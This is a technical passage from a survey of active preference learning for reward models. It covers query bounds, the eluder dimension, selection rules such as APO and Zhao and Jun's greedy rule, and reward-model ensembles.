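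AURORA adds up the widths of the contexts it has asked about. While the total is below $\gamma = \sqrt{mT/\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of possible responses, it draws uniformly from the candidates, because its losses so far must be small. Once the total reaches $\gamma$, it favours candidates with higher estimated rewards. A candidate whose estimated reward is $g$ below the highest gets probability $1/(m+\gamma g)$, and the best candidate gets the remaining probability. With two responses and $\gamma = 50$, a response that is 0.1 behind gets a probability of 14%, and one that is 0.4 behind gets 4.5%.

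The uniform phase draws its two responses independently, so when there are two candidates it compares a response with itself half the time. Those comparisons provide no information, so a practical version would draw two different responses.

### The link between binary disagreement and width

Under the uniform gap assumption, the best response in every context has a true reward at least $\Delta$ higher than any other response. If the true function is in the consistent set, any disagreement about which response is best means the width is at least $\Delta$.

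To see why, let $a^*$ be the truly best response in a context where the models disagree. Some consistent function $f'$ ranks a different response $a'$ first. The true function $f^*$ has $f^*(x,a^*,a') \ge \Delta$, while $f'(x,a^*,a') \le 0$. The two functions therefore differ by at least $\Delta$ on this pair, and both responses are candidates, so

$$w(x) \ge f^*(x,a^*,a') - f'(x,a^*,a') \ge \Delta$$

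Since the width is zero when the models agree, it cannot lie between 0 and $\Delta$. In the four-model example, the models disagreed in context 2 with a width of only 0.2, which could not happen if the best response always led by 0.5.

### The eluder dimension

Every question now requires a width of at least $\Delta$, so the number of questions is limited if widths cannot stay large for long. How quickly they shrink depends on how much we learn about other comparisons from each answer. The eluder dimension, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this.

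A comparison consists of a context and a pair of responses. A new comparison is independent of earlier ones at scale $\varepsilon$ if two functions in the class almost agree on the earlier ones (their squared differences sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$) but differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on the new one. The eluder dimension at scale $\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which, for some $\varepsilon' \geq \varepsilon$, each comparison is independent of those before it at scale $\varepsilon'$.

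If a class of reward models allows an unrelated reward difference in each of 1,000 contexts with two responses, its eluder dimension is 1,000, because labels in one context don't help predict the difference in another. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ features, the dimension is about $k$, up to a logarithmic factor, however many contexts there are. The dimension is infinite for thresholds on a line. In an endless decreasing sequence of contexts such as 0.9, 0.8, 0.75 and so on, a threshold just below the newest context and one just above it agree about all the earlier contexts but disagree about the newest.

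With $d$ for the eluder dimension, Sekhari and colleagues prove that consistent functions can differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most

$$\Big(\frac{4\beta}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)\,d$$

of the pairs that the learner has compared. With $\beta=5$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $d=10$, the limit is 810.

The proof works by sorting earlier comparisons into separate groups. Any two functions in the consistent set are both close to the recorded estimates, so their squared differences over all past comparisons sum to at most $4\beta$. If they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a new comparison that depends on each of several separate groups, their squared differences within each group must sum to more than $\varepsilon^2$, so there can be at most $4\beta/\varepsilon^2$ such groups. No group can hold more than $d$ comparisons that are each independent of those before them, so in a long sequence of such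 comparisons, some comparison would have to depend on more groups than this limit allows, and the sequence must therefore end.

This limit applies to the pairs that the learner compared, and the pair with the large width may have been a different one. While the learner draws uniformly, it picks any given pair of candidates with probability at least $1/m^2$, so the limit on the number of questions is larger by a factor of about $m^2$.

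### Bounds on lost reward and on questions

Regret here means the total reward that the learner loses by giving responses other than the best one, counting both responses in each pair. Ignoring constants and logarithms, AURORA guarantees that

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \min\Big\{\sqrt{mT\beta},\ \frac{m^2\beta^2 d}{\Delta}\Big\}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim \min\Big\{T,\ \frac{m^3\beta^3 d^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

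The first term in each pair holds for any problem that meets the basic assumptions. The second term hardly grows with the number of contexts, so when $d$ is small and $\Delta$ is large, the learner eventually asks about very few new contexts. The learner does not need to know $\Delta$ in advance. The bound on questions has a leading constant of 3,136, which is another reason to read it as a growth rate rather than an estimate of how many questions the learner will ask. An extension to tasks with several steps runs a separate copy of AURORA for each step, which multiplies both bounds by the number of steps.

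The $d^2$ in the bound may be an artefact of the proof. If the summed widths never reach the level at which AURORA changes how it draws pairs, the bound is roughly $m^2\beta d/\Delta^2$ questions, which is linear in $d$. Otherwise, $T$ is at most roughly $m^3\beta^3d^2/\Delta^2$, and the proof bounds the number of questions by $T$, as if AURORA asked about every context. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could improve the dependence on $d$.

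The dependence on $\Delta$ cannot improve by more than logarithmic factors. For any gap $\Delta$, an algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ must ask at least on the order of $m/\Delta^2$ questions on some problem with that gap, once $T$ is large. The number grows as $1/\Delta^2$ for the same reason that halving a coin's slight bias quadruples the number of flips needed to detect it. A second lower bound shows that no algorithm can keep regret below the order of $\sqrt{mT}$ on every problem. The problems in these proofs have no contexts, so the proofs do not establish how the number of questions must depend on $d$.

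### Near-ties

A uniform gap is a strong assumption for language models, which often produce two answers of nearly equal quality. AURORA runs unchanged without it, but the guarantee is weaker. Let $T_\varepsilon$ be the number of contexts in which the best response leads the second best by at most $\varepsilon$. The bound on questions becomes

$$\min\Big\{T,\ \min_{\varepsilon>0}\Big(\frac{T_\varepsilon^2\,\beta}{m} + \frac{m^3\beta^3 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)\Big\}$$

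Near-ties are a problem because consistent models can keep disagreeing about which of two almost equal responses is better long after they agree about everything else. Suppose that B's lead over A in the threshold example is $x-0.5$ instead of a sudden jump, and that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. Then neither response leads by more than $\varepsilon$ in about $2\varepsilon T$ contexts. Whatever $\varepsilon$ we choose, at least one of the two terms in the bound is of order $T$ or more, so the guarantee is no better than asking every time.

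The actual number of questions should be lower. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated threshold is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. By a rough calculation, a learner that asks whenever a context is within two standard errors of the estimated threshold would ask roughly 520 questions in the first 1,000 contexts and 52,000 in the first million. The error-free version with a jump needed only 14 and 27 questions for the same numbers of contexts. By the end, most of the questions would be about responses whose rewards differ by 0.02 or less.

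The same arguments support a graded rule that avoids this waste. If the learner asks only when the width is above 0.1, each response it gives without asking loses at most 0.1. The eluder dimension limits how often the width can exceed 0.1, even without a gap. In the example, the learner would stop asking after about 6,400 questions, however many contexts arrived. However, losses of up to 0.1 per response can continue indefinitely.

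AURORA's own bound becomes useful when near-ties are rare enough. If the share of contexts with a lead below $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, the number of questions grows at most as $T^{2/3}$, ignoring the other factors.

### Random contexts and the disagreement coefficient

AURORA's guarantees cover contexts in any order, so they can be far too pessimistic when contexts arrive at random. In the threshold example, an extreme case, the eluder dimension is infinite, so the bound on questions is $T$. Yet about 14 questions are enough for 1,000 random contexts.

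Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, study random contexts with a measure from active learning, the disagreement coefficient. Take every policy that differs from the best policy $\pi^*$ in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of contexts, and call this set $\Pi_\varepsilon$. Find the share of contexts in which at least one of these policies differs from $\pi^*$, and divide it by $\varepsilon$. The coefficient is the largest such ratio for any $\varepsilon$ above a chosen minimum $\varepsilon_0$:

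$$\theta(\varepsilon_0) = \sup_{\varepsilon \ge \varepsilon_0} \frac{P\big(x : \pi(x) \ne \pi^*(x) \text{ for some } \pi \in \Pi_\varepsilon\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

In the threshold example, the policies in $\Pi_\varepsilon$ have thresholds between $0.5-\varepsilon$ and $0.5+\varepsilon$. The contexts where at least one of them differs from the best policy make up a share $2\varepsilon$ of all contexts, so the coefficient is 2, which also multiplies $\ln T$ in the count of questions. The coefficient is much larger, 1,000, if there are 1,000 equally common types of prompt and the class can reverse the choice on any one type without affecting the others. For every type, some policy differs from the best one on that type alone, so the learner would have to ask about each type separately.

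Foster and colleagues analyse a setting in which the learner sees the reward of every action it takes and does not compare pairs. They show that with a uniform gap and a small coefficient, regret can grow as $m\log|\mathcal{F}|/\Delta$, where $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of functions in the class. For some classes without these properties, regret must grow with $|\mathcal{F}|$ itself, so a million functions contribute a factor of a million instead of about 14. They also construct classes for which no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the coefficient.

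A second version of the coefficient accounts for how far functions differ, as the width does. If rewards are a weighted sum of $k$ features, this version is at most $k$ for any distribution of contexts, whereas the first version is small only for well-behaved distributions. Under a mild technical condition, the second version is at most four times the eluder dimension and can be much smaller.

Their algorithm, AdaCB, has one setting that adjusts exploration according to how often a context has more than one candidate action, and another that adjusts it according to the average width. The two settings give different guarantees, and combining them in a single method is an open problem.

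These theorems bound the lost reward but not the number of labels. Sekhari and colleagues expect that a version of AURORA for random contexts could replace the eluder dimension with the second coefficient, but they do not prove it.

### Large reward differences

AURORA's analysis restricts reward differences to between −1 and 1, where the logistic function is fairly steep. Real reward models often give larger differences, where the curve is almost flat. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 9 means a 99.988% preference and a difference of 11 means 99.998%, so telling them apart takes a huge number of answers. If differences could reach 10, the factor $1/\alpha^2$ in AURORA's tolerance would rise from about 26 to nearly 500 million.

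In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) reduce the effect of this flatness on regret. Many earlier bounds multiply the main regret term by $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the smallest slope, or about 22,000 when rewards range from −5 to 5. The paper's algorithm, GINOP, keeps every reward function whose total penalty is within a tolerance of the best fit. It then picks the pair of options with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two rewards.

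The analysis uses a new version of the eluder dimension, which weights each squared error by the slope of the logistic function at the true difference. If the true difference is 0 and a model's estimate is 2, the weighted error is 1. If the true difference is 10 and the estimate is 8, the weighted error is only 0.0002. The smaller weight makes sense because differences of 8 and 10 both imply that people will almost always prefer the same response.

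With this measure, the main term in the regret bound no longer contains $\kappa$. For rewards that are a weighted sum of $k$ features, the bound is about $2k\sqrt{T}+\kappa k^3$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term grows with $k$ and $T$ at the same rate as the known lower bound, which supports the paper's conclusion that comparisons can be as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward. However, with 10 features and rewards from −5 to 5, the second term is larger until $T$ reaches about a trillion. The bound is a clear theoretical advance, but it gives little information about regret at the smaller numbers of comparisons that people can provide. In simulations with 2,000 rounds and 30 options, GINOP had lower regret than nearly all the methods it was compared with, though one method for smooth non-linear rewards performed about as well.

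GINOP has no contexts and requests a comparison in every round. Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore improve the theory of which pair to compare, but not AURORA's bound on the number of questions. Their measure might also give a better bound for a learner that chooses when to ask, but showing this would need a new proof.

### When the assumptions fail

The most important assumption is realizability, meaning the true preference function belongs to the model class. Without it, all the consistent models can agree on the wrong response, in which case the learner never requests the labels that would reveal the mistake.

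Suppose that in the original threshold example, B is better only between 0.5 and 0.9, but every model still has a single threshold. The outcome depends on the first context above 0.5, which has an 80% chance of being below 0.9. If it is, B wins, the models agree on B in every higher context, and the learner is wrong in 10% of contexts from then on. Otherwise A wins, the models agree on A in every lower context, and the learner is wrong in 40%. In both cases, the learner never asks about the contexts it gets wrong. A looser tolerance protects it only temporarily, because once the models agree about those contexts, it gets no more labels there that could correct them.

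A developer can check for errors that the models share by labelling a random sample of the contexts on which they agree. If the models are wrong in 10% of those contexts and the labels are reliable, 22 labels have a 90% chance of exposing at least one error.

Realizability also matters for learners that ask every time. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) defines regret by comparing a learner's choices in each context with the strongest reply to them. Without realizability, no algorithm can guarantee that this form of regret grows more slowly than the number of contexts. An algorithm can still do nearly as well as the best policy in a fixed set, but that policy may be poor.

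AURORA also assumes that preferences are transitive, so every function in the class has a best response. If people instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time, there is no best response, and neither the list of candidates nor the gap has a clear meaning. Reward models are always transitive, so none can represent such a cycle, which is another failure of realizability. Given equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, so the learner would treat the cycle as a three-way tie and could keep asking about it.

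Saha and Krishnamurthy avoid assuming transitivity by treating the choice as a game between two players. Their algorithm looks for a probability distribution over responses that no other response beats on average. In the example, each response gets a probability of one third. But the algorithm requests a comparison in every round, so it doesn't reduce the number of labels.

Last, the learner must be able to compute the consistent set, or at least the candidates it implies. Foster and colleagues show how to find the candidates by solving a series of regression problems. For a convex class, where the average of any two functions is also in the class, the number of problems per context is roughly the number of responses. For other classes, the method multiplies this number by $T^2$, where $T$ is the number of contexts, so 1,000 contexts would multiply it by a million. With a neural network,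 solving each problem would require a training run, which might not find the best fit. Efficient computation for general classes is also an open problem for GINOP.

A learner whose set also includes inconsistent models will ask unnecessary questions, but it can still trust the answer when all the models agree. Leaving out consistent models is more dangerous. In the threshold example, suppose the learner keeps only five thresholds, drawn at random from the interval between $L$ and $R$. On average, they span two thirds of the interval. In the remaining third, all five pick the same response even though the full consistent set does not, so the learner skips a question it needed to ask.

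## Theory: choosing the next context from a pool

Developers usually have a pool of prompts before they hire anyone to label them. They can score every prompt, send the highest-scoring one to a rater, update the scores and repeat. The budget fixes the number of labels, so the learner decides only which prompt to label and which two responses to compare. The usual alternative is to pick prompts uniformly at random.

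### How uniform sampling can fail

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, prove that uniform sampling can leave a shortfall in reward that does not shrink towards zero. Their proof constructs a pool of $N$ contexts, each with the same two responses, A and B. The reward is a weighted sum of two features, with weights $\theta$. If $z$ is the features of A minus the features of B, then A leads B by $\theta \cdot z$. All the contexts but one have the same $z$:

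$$\theta^* = \alpha\Big(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big), \qquad z_{\text{ordinary}} = (1, 0), \qquad z_{\text{atypical}} = \Big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

Under the true weights $\theta^*$, A leads by $\alpha/2$ in every context, but labels from the ordinary contexts give information only about the first weight.

With 1,000 contexts and 100 labels, uniform sampling misses the atypical context about 90% of the time ($0.999^{100}$). The proof sets $\alpha = 2\ln(N-1)$, which is 13.8 here, so A leads B by 6.9 in reward and wins 99.9% of comparisons. About 82% of the time, the learner both misses the atypical context and sees A win all 100 comparisons. In that case, the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ are (13.8, 0). These weights put A behind B by 6.9 in the atypical context, so the learner picks B there and loses 6.9 in reward.

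The example is contrived. The loss occurs in one context out of 1,000, so the average loss is only 0.007. The pool also has to be much larger than the budget. With 10,000 labels, uniform sampling would almost never miss the atypical context, so the proof would need a bigger pool.

The huge rewards, however, are mostly a convenience for the proof. If $\alpha$ were 2, A's reward would exceed B's by 1, and A would win 73% of comparisons. From the labels, a learner could infer that the first weight is near 1 but could not infer the second. A learner that prefers small weights would set the second to zero, pick B in the atypical context and lose 1 in reward.

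It matters more that only one context has unusual features. If all 1,000 contexts had unrelated features, 100 labels would be too few to learn about all of them, whatever the selection rule.

### Uncertainty as a length

A learner that measures its uncertainty would notice the atypical context. For linear rewards, the measurement has a simple form. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the feature differences of the pairs that people have compared, $\hat\theta$ the best-fitting weights and $\dot\sigma$ the slope of the logistic function. Near $\hat\theta$, the total penalty on the data is approximately

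$$L(\theta) \approx L(\hat\theta) + \tfrac12 (\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H\, (\theta-\hat\theta), \qquad H = \sum_{s=1}^{n} \dot\sigma(\hat\theta\cdot z_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

$H$ is the information matrix. With a tolerance of $\tau$, the consistent set is therefore the ellipsoid $(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top H (\theta-\hat\theta) \le 2\tau$. Across the ellipsoid, the reward difference for a pair $z$ takes every value in the range

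$$\hat\theta\cdot z \;\pm\; \sqrt{2\tau}\,\|z\|_{H^{-1}}, \qquad \|z\|_{H^{-1}} = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

We can check this against the earlier context in which 73 of 100 people preferred A. $H$ is 19.7 there, so a tolerance of 2 gives $1 \pm 0.45$, close to the exact range of 0.56 to 1.46.

The most that two consistent models can disagree about a pair's reward difference is therefore $2\sqrt{2\tau}$ times the length $\|z\|_{H^{-1}}$. The multiplier is the same for every pair, so ranking pairs by length also ranks them by this maximum disagreement. If the plausible weights follow a normal distribution with covariance $H^{-1}$, the squared length is also the variance of the reward difference.

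A simpler matrix gives every label the same weight: $V = \lambda I + \sum_s z_s z_s^\top$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small starting value. With $\lambda = 1$ and 99 labels on pairs with $z = (1,0)$, $V$ has diagonal entries 100 and 1. The length of $(1,0)$ is $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and the length of $(0,1)$ is 1. One label on a pair with $z = (0,1)$ raises the second diagonal entry to 2 and lowers that length to 0.71. One more label on $(1,0)$ would lower its length only to 0.0995.

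These lengths can also be computed for unlabelled contexts. A new prompt whose responses differ by $(1,0)$ has a length of 0.1, and one whose responses differ by $(0.6, 0.8)$ has a length of 0.80, almost all of it from the second feature.

The approximation requires fixed features. A language model has fixed features only if the developer freezes the network and trains just the final layer, which turns those features into a reward. $V$ also does not depend on how people answer, so a learner that relies on $V$ could choose all its questions before collecting any labels.

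### Active Preference Optimization

Das and colleagues call their algorithm Active Preference Optimization (APO). In each round, it fits the weights, finds the pair with the greatest length under $H^{-1}$ for each context, and sends the rater the longest of these pairs with its context. After $T$ labels, APO averages the weights from all rounds and picks the response with the highest reward under that average.

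APO succeeds on the problem where uniform sampling fails. All contexts start with equal lengths. A label on an ordinary context shortens the other ordinary contexts more than the atypical one, so APO selects the atypical context for its first or second comparison. If A wins both comparisons, the best-fitting weights of length at most $\alpha$ equal the true weights.

Das and colleagues also prove a general guarantee. With high probability, APO's choice in every context falls short of the best response by at most about

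$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is again 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic function. The proof bounds the loss in a context by the error in the weights times the length of the difference between the best response and APO's choice. That difference is never longer than the pair APO asked about in the same round, because APO always asks about the longest. The lengths of those pairs also have to shrink on average, since each label shortens the pair it concerns.

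This bound is very loose. With 10 features and $\kappa$ at 22,000, as before, it reaches 0.1 only after 220 million labels. It also does not show that APO does better than uniform sampling in the 1,000-context example. There $\kappa$ is about a million, so the bound stays above 6.9 until APO has collected about 84,000 labels, and by then uniform sampling would also have found the atypical context. The evidence that APO does better in that example comes from following its rule step by step.

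A more general version of APO works with any class of preference functions with finite eluder dimension. It scores a pair of responses by its width, the largest gap between two functions consistent with the data. It discards responses that are clearly worse than another and removes a context from the pool once only one response remains. Binary disagreement therefore roughly determines which contexts stay in the pool, and width determines which comes next. AURORA uses the same two measures to determine whether to ask and which pair to compare. For linear rewards, the general version's bound is larger than the original's by a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$.

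For experiments with language models, Das and colleagues use $V$ in place of $H$ and label the pairs in batches. Each batch consists of the highest-scoring pairs, and the scores stay fixed until the batch is complete, which can waste labels on similar prompts. If 50 prompts all have $z = (0,1)$ and a length of 1, they could all enter the same batch, even though ten labels would reduce the length to 0.30.

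In the first test, a sentiment classifier labelled pairs of film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. A reward model trained with APO on 5% of the 5,000 pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40% of them. In a comparison of policies trained with reward models, the APO policy beat the random-sampling policy 60% of the time, with a quarter as many labels.

Another test used the language model Gemma-2B and conversations from Anthropic's dataset on helpful and harmless behaviour, and an existing reward model supplied the labels. APO's policy again won 60% of comparisons, here with equal budgets of 2,000 labels. Das and colleagues had raised the share of close pairs in the pool to 56%, from about 43% in the source data, and they acknowledge that such a pool makes careful selection more important. Neither test used labels from people, and both compared APO only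 with random sampling.

### Uncertainty about the best response's value

An earlier algorithm scores contexts by how uncertain the value of the best response is. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, call their problem the active contextual dueling bandit, because the learner chooses the contexts and learns from comparisons, or duels. Their algorithm estimates each response's Borda score, the probability that it beats a response drawn at random. If $U$ and $L$ are the upper and lower limits of its estimate, the score of a context is

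$$s(x) = \max_a U(x,a) - \max_a L(x,a)$$

Suppose response A's Borda score is between 0.90 and 0.95, and response B's is between 0.1 and 0.6. The context scores only 0.05, because B cannot be the best response and so the uncertainty about it does not matter. APO could give the same context a high score. The rule measures uncertainty about how good the best response is, which can be high even when it is clear which response is best. For example, if A's score is between 0.6 and 0.9 and B's is between 0.1 and 0.2, the context scores 0.3 even though A is certainly better.

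Within the chosen context, the algorithm compares the response that has the highest upper limit with a random one. The final policy picks the response with the highest lower limit recorded at any point in training.

Mehta and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst context shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$ for linear rewards. The proof assumes that the reward and the Borda score are both smooth functions of the same kind. Das and colleagues object that this assumption does not hold in general under the Bradley-Terry model, where the Borda score is a non-linear function of the features even if the reward is linear. They also argue that comparisons with a random response waste labels, since the random response almost always loses.

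The second objection is especially serious for language models, because a random string of words is gibberish. The version for language models therefore draws the opponent from the model before preference training. It trains the policy by DPO and estimates uncertainty with dropout, switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much the predictions vary.

Mehta and colleagues tested this version in eight combinations of model and dataset, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini as the oracle and GPT-4o as the judge. They report that it consistently beat uniform sampling, particularly late in training, but describe the results as "somewhat noisy with high standard error". The two methods differed in how they chose both prompts and responses, so the test can't separate the benefit of choosing better prompts from the benefit of choosing better pairs of responses.

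A smaller test with artificial rewards isolates the effect of choosing contexts. It compared the full algorithm with a method that picked contexts uniformly but chose responses by the same rule. Across ten artificial reward functions, the full algorithm had a lower loss in both the median and the worst context.

### Allowing for the estimated difference

Like variance, APO's score counts disagreement that doesn't affect which response the models prefer. Suppose the estimated reward difference for pair P is 3, with a consistent range of 1 to 5, and the estimate for pair Q is 0.1, with a range of −0.3 to 0.5. APO would choose P because its range is wider, although the models disagree about which response is better only for Q, whose range includes zero. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, make this objection to any rule based only on width. They aim to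 identify the better response in every pair in the pool, so they want to keep labelling until no range includes zero.

The number of labels this takes depends on how close the pairs are. Let $\lambda_z$ be the share of labels that goes to pair $z$, and let $H(\lambda)$ be the information matrix for those shares. The main term in Zhao and Jun's guarantee is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{\|z\|^2_{H(\lambda)^{-1}}}{(\theta^*\cdot z)^2}$$

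The ratio is the squared uncertainty about a pair divided by its squared reward difference. Suppose 100 pairs have unrelated features, and the reward difference is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. If every pair gets the same share of labels, the largest ratio is about 40,100. The best split gives 44% of the labels to the last pair and lowers the largest ratio to about 904.

APO's rule splits labels almost equally in such an example. With $d$ unrelated pairs, one of which has a small difference of $\varepsilon$, Zhao and Jun show that this requires on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. Their own greedy rule needs on the order of $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. It picks the pair with the largest value of

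$$D(z) - |\hat\theta\cdot z|$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the consistent range. The score is $2-3=-1$ for pair P and $0.4-0.1=0.3$ for pair Q. It is positive exactly when consistent models prefer different responses, so its sign gives the same answer as binary disagreement. When it is positive, its size is the most reward that the developer could lose by picking the response with the higher estimate.

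Using the estimated difference without the width would be a mistake. Zhao and Jun tested this on an artificial pool in which all 40 close pairs shared one feature direction, apart from the component that set their small margins. A rule that always chose the smallest estimated difference used most of its labels on those 40 pairs. It left many of the other 60 unsettled and did much worse than every other method, including random sampling.

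The guarantee for arbitrary pools applies to a separate algorithm. In each round, it divides the labels according to the latest estimates and then drops the pairs whose estimated differences are clearly larger than the remaining error. At the end, it has to repeat all the questions from these rounds, because the error bound does not hold when earlier answers influence which questions come later.

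The guarantee includes other terms that can be far larger than $\rho^*$. In the example with 100 pairs, the initial phase alone would take more than 200 million labels at 95% confidence. The algorithm also requires, as an input, a lower bound on the slope of the logistic function at the true reward differences. In their test, Zhao and Jun used a practical version with an initial phase of only five labels per feature.

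Their lower bound is more informative about realistic budgets. It applies to any strategy that identifies every better response with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever the true weights, as long as there are no exact ties. The average number of labels must be at least

$$8\,\kappa_B\,\rho^* \ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

where $\kappa_B$ is the slope of the logistic function at the largest true difference. For the 100 pairs and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 3,000 labels. The bound shows that $\rho^*$ is close to the right measure of difficulty when reward differences are moderate. With differences of up to 10, however, the factor $8\kappa_B$ falls to about 0.0004, which leaves a large gap between what the algorithm is proven to achieve and what any algorithm must spend.

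### Policies that plausible rewards rank in opposite orders

Disagreement about rewards can also lead a learner to ask about behaviour that no good policy would show. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for tasks with many steps, such as moving objects with a robot arm. The learner has a fixed set of recordings of behaviour, without rewards, and asks for a preference between two of them.

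In the version they analyse, the learner keeps the set $\mathcal{C}$ of reward functions that fit the answers so far. It then lists the candidate policies $\Pi$, each of which is optimal under at least one of those reward functions. Writing $v_R(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$, it looks for

$$\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2\in\Pi}\;\max_{R_1,R_2\in\mathcal{C}} \Big[\big(v_{R_1}(\pi_1)-v_{R_1}(\pi_2)\big)-\big(v_{R_2}(\pi_1)-v_{R_2}(\pi_2)\big)\Big]$$

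This is the width over candidates, with whole policies in place of responses. Because both policies are candidates, some plausible reward function makes $\pi_1$ at least as good as $\pi_2$, and another makes $\pi_2$ at least as good as $\pi_1$. The largest gap must therefore span zero, so the two reward functions that produce it rank the policies in opposite orders, unless at least one of them rates the policies equal. The learner draws a recording from each policy and asks which is better. Either answer counts against one of the two reward functions.

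Yang and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the loss. One part shrinks as the collection of recordings grows, and the other shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of questions.

The practical version trains several reward models and a value function for each. It then picks the two recordings whose difference in value varies most between two of the value functions. The search covers all the recordings, not only the candidates, so the two value functions may rank the recordings in the same order and differ only in the margin.

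Even so, the method did well with only ten questions per task. In one comparison on seven robot-arm tasks, Yang and colleagues varied only how the learner chose its questions. The average score was 83 for OPRIDE, 57 for plain disagreement among reward models and 58 for random questions. More than two thirds of OPRIDE's gain over plain disagreement came from two tasks. The experiment supports judging disagreement by its effect on decisions, but Yang and colleagues did not test language models.

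A policy for a language model covers every prompt, so its value is an average over the prompts that users send. To apply the idea here, a developer would have to find two plausible policies with very different values and then choose the prompt on which a person will compare their responses.

### Worst context, average use or an accurate reward model

The best context to label can depend on the developer's goal, even when the models and data stay the same. Suppose there are three types of prompt with unrelated features, and response A has a higher estimated reward than response B in each.

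| Prompt | Share of use | A's estimated lead | Consistent range | Most that choosing A could lose | Loss × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Rare | 1% | 1 | −1 to 3 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Settled | 9% | 4 | 1 to 7 | 0 | 0 |

To limit the loss in the worst context, the developer should label the rare prompt. To limit the average loss, they should label the common prompt, where one more label lowers the last column's total about five times as much as one on the rare prompt. To learn the size of every reward difference, they should label the settled prompt, which has the widest range. APO would also choose the settled prompt because its score leaves out A's estimated lead, even though its guarantee concerns the worst context.

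Mehta and colleagues defend the worst-case goal on the grounds that it is stronger than the average-case goal. If the loss is small in every context, the average is small for any mix of prompts, which is useful to a developer who does not know what users will ask. Zhao and Jun reply that the goal depends on only one context and only the top response there. A reward model could swap the second- and third-best responses in every context without any loss by this measure.

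Another problem with using the worst case as a safety goal is that, under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference measures how reliably people prefer one response, not how much harm the other would do. If 95% of people prefer one birthday poem to another and 73% prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, the two poems have the larger reward difference. A developer who worries about severe mistakes therefore has to weight contexts separately by their stakes. Without those weights, a worst-case rule may also use labels on garbled or bizarre prompts just because their features are unusual.

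Targeting the average requires a sample of the prompts that users are likely to send. It also requires the developer to count how a label on one prompt helps with others. In the linear case, labelling a pair with feature difference $u$ reduces the squared length of another difference $z$ by

$$\frac{(z^\top V^{-1} u)^2}{1+u^\top V^{-1}u}$$

The developer can average this reduction over the sample and choose the label with the largest average. When the data are very uneven, this often gives the same choice as a worst-case rule. For example, if $V$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, labelling $(0,1)$ lowers the squared length of that difference by 0.5, while labelling $(1,0)$ lowers the squared length of that difference by only about 0.0001. If every prompt involves one of these two differences, labelling $(0,1)$ gives the larger average reduction unless fewer than about one prompt in 5,000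 involves it.

Accuracy across all pairs is a reasonable goal for a reward model with several uses, but it counts a mistake between two nearly equal responses as much as a serious one. In an example like Zhao and Jun's, the best split uses 44% of the labels on a pair whose rewards differ by 0.1. If the developer can accept losing that much reward, only the other 99 pairs matter. The largest ratio for those pairs is about 509 with an equal split and 503 with the best one, so APO's rule is almost optimal. With an exact tie, the algorithm behind Zhao and Jun's guarantee might never finish. A developer could avoid this by setting a minimum reward difference to resolve, but the right minimum depends on how the reward model's mistakes affect the language model trained on it, which Zhao and Jun leave as an open question.

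## Replacing the full set of consistent models with a small ensemble

For linear rewards, an ellipsoid describes the full set of models consistent with the preference data. For large neural networks, the consistent set has no such description, so developers train or sample a few models and use their disagreement to estimate disagreement across the full set. The quality of that estimate depends on how they obtain the models.

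### Ways to build an ensemble

The most direct way to build an ensemble is to train several complete reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Five models need about five times the training compute and storage of one, and the developer has to run all five on every response. The members usually start from the same pretrained language model, because pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Some developers also give each member a different random sample of the comparisons, a method called bootstrapping.

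A method that takes less compute uses one frozen language model for all the ensemble members. The developer runs the model once per response and feeds the resulting embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, into several small networks called heads, which each output a reward. If the language model has 2 billion parameters and each head has 1 million, ten heads add only 0.5% to the parameter count. But the heads can only use what is in the embedding. If two responses have the same embedding, each head gives both the same reward, even if one contains a serious mistake.

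Heads that learn from the same embedding and the same labels can also become too similar. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that ties each head's parameters $\theta_k$ to their own random starting values:

$$\text{loss}_k = L(\theta_k) + \lambda\,\|\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{init}}\|^2$$

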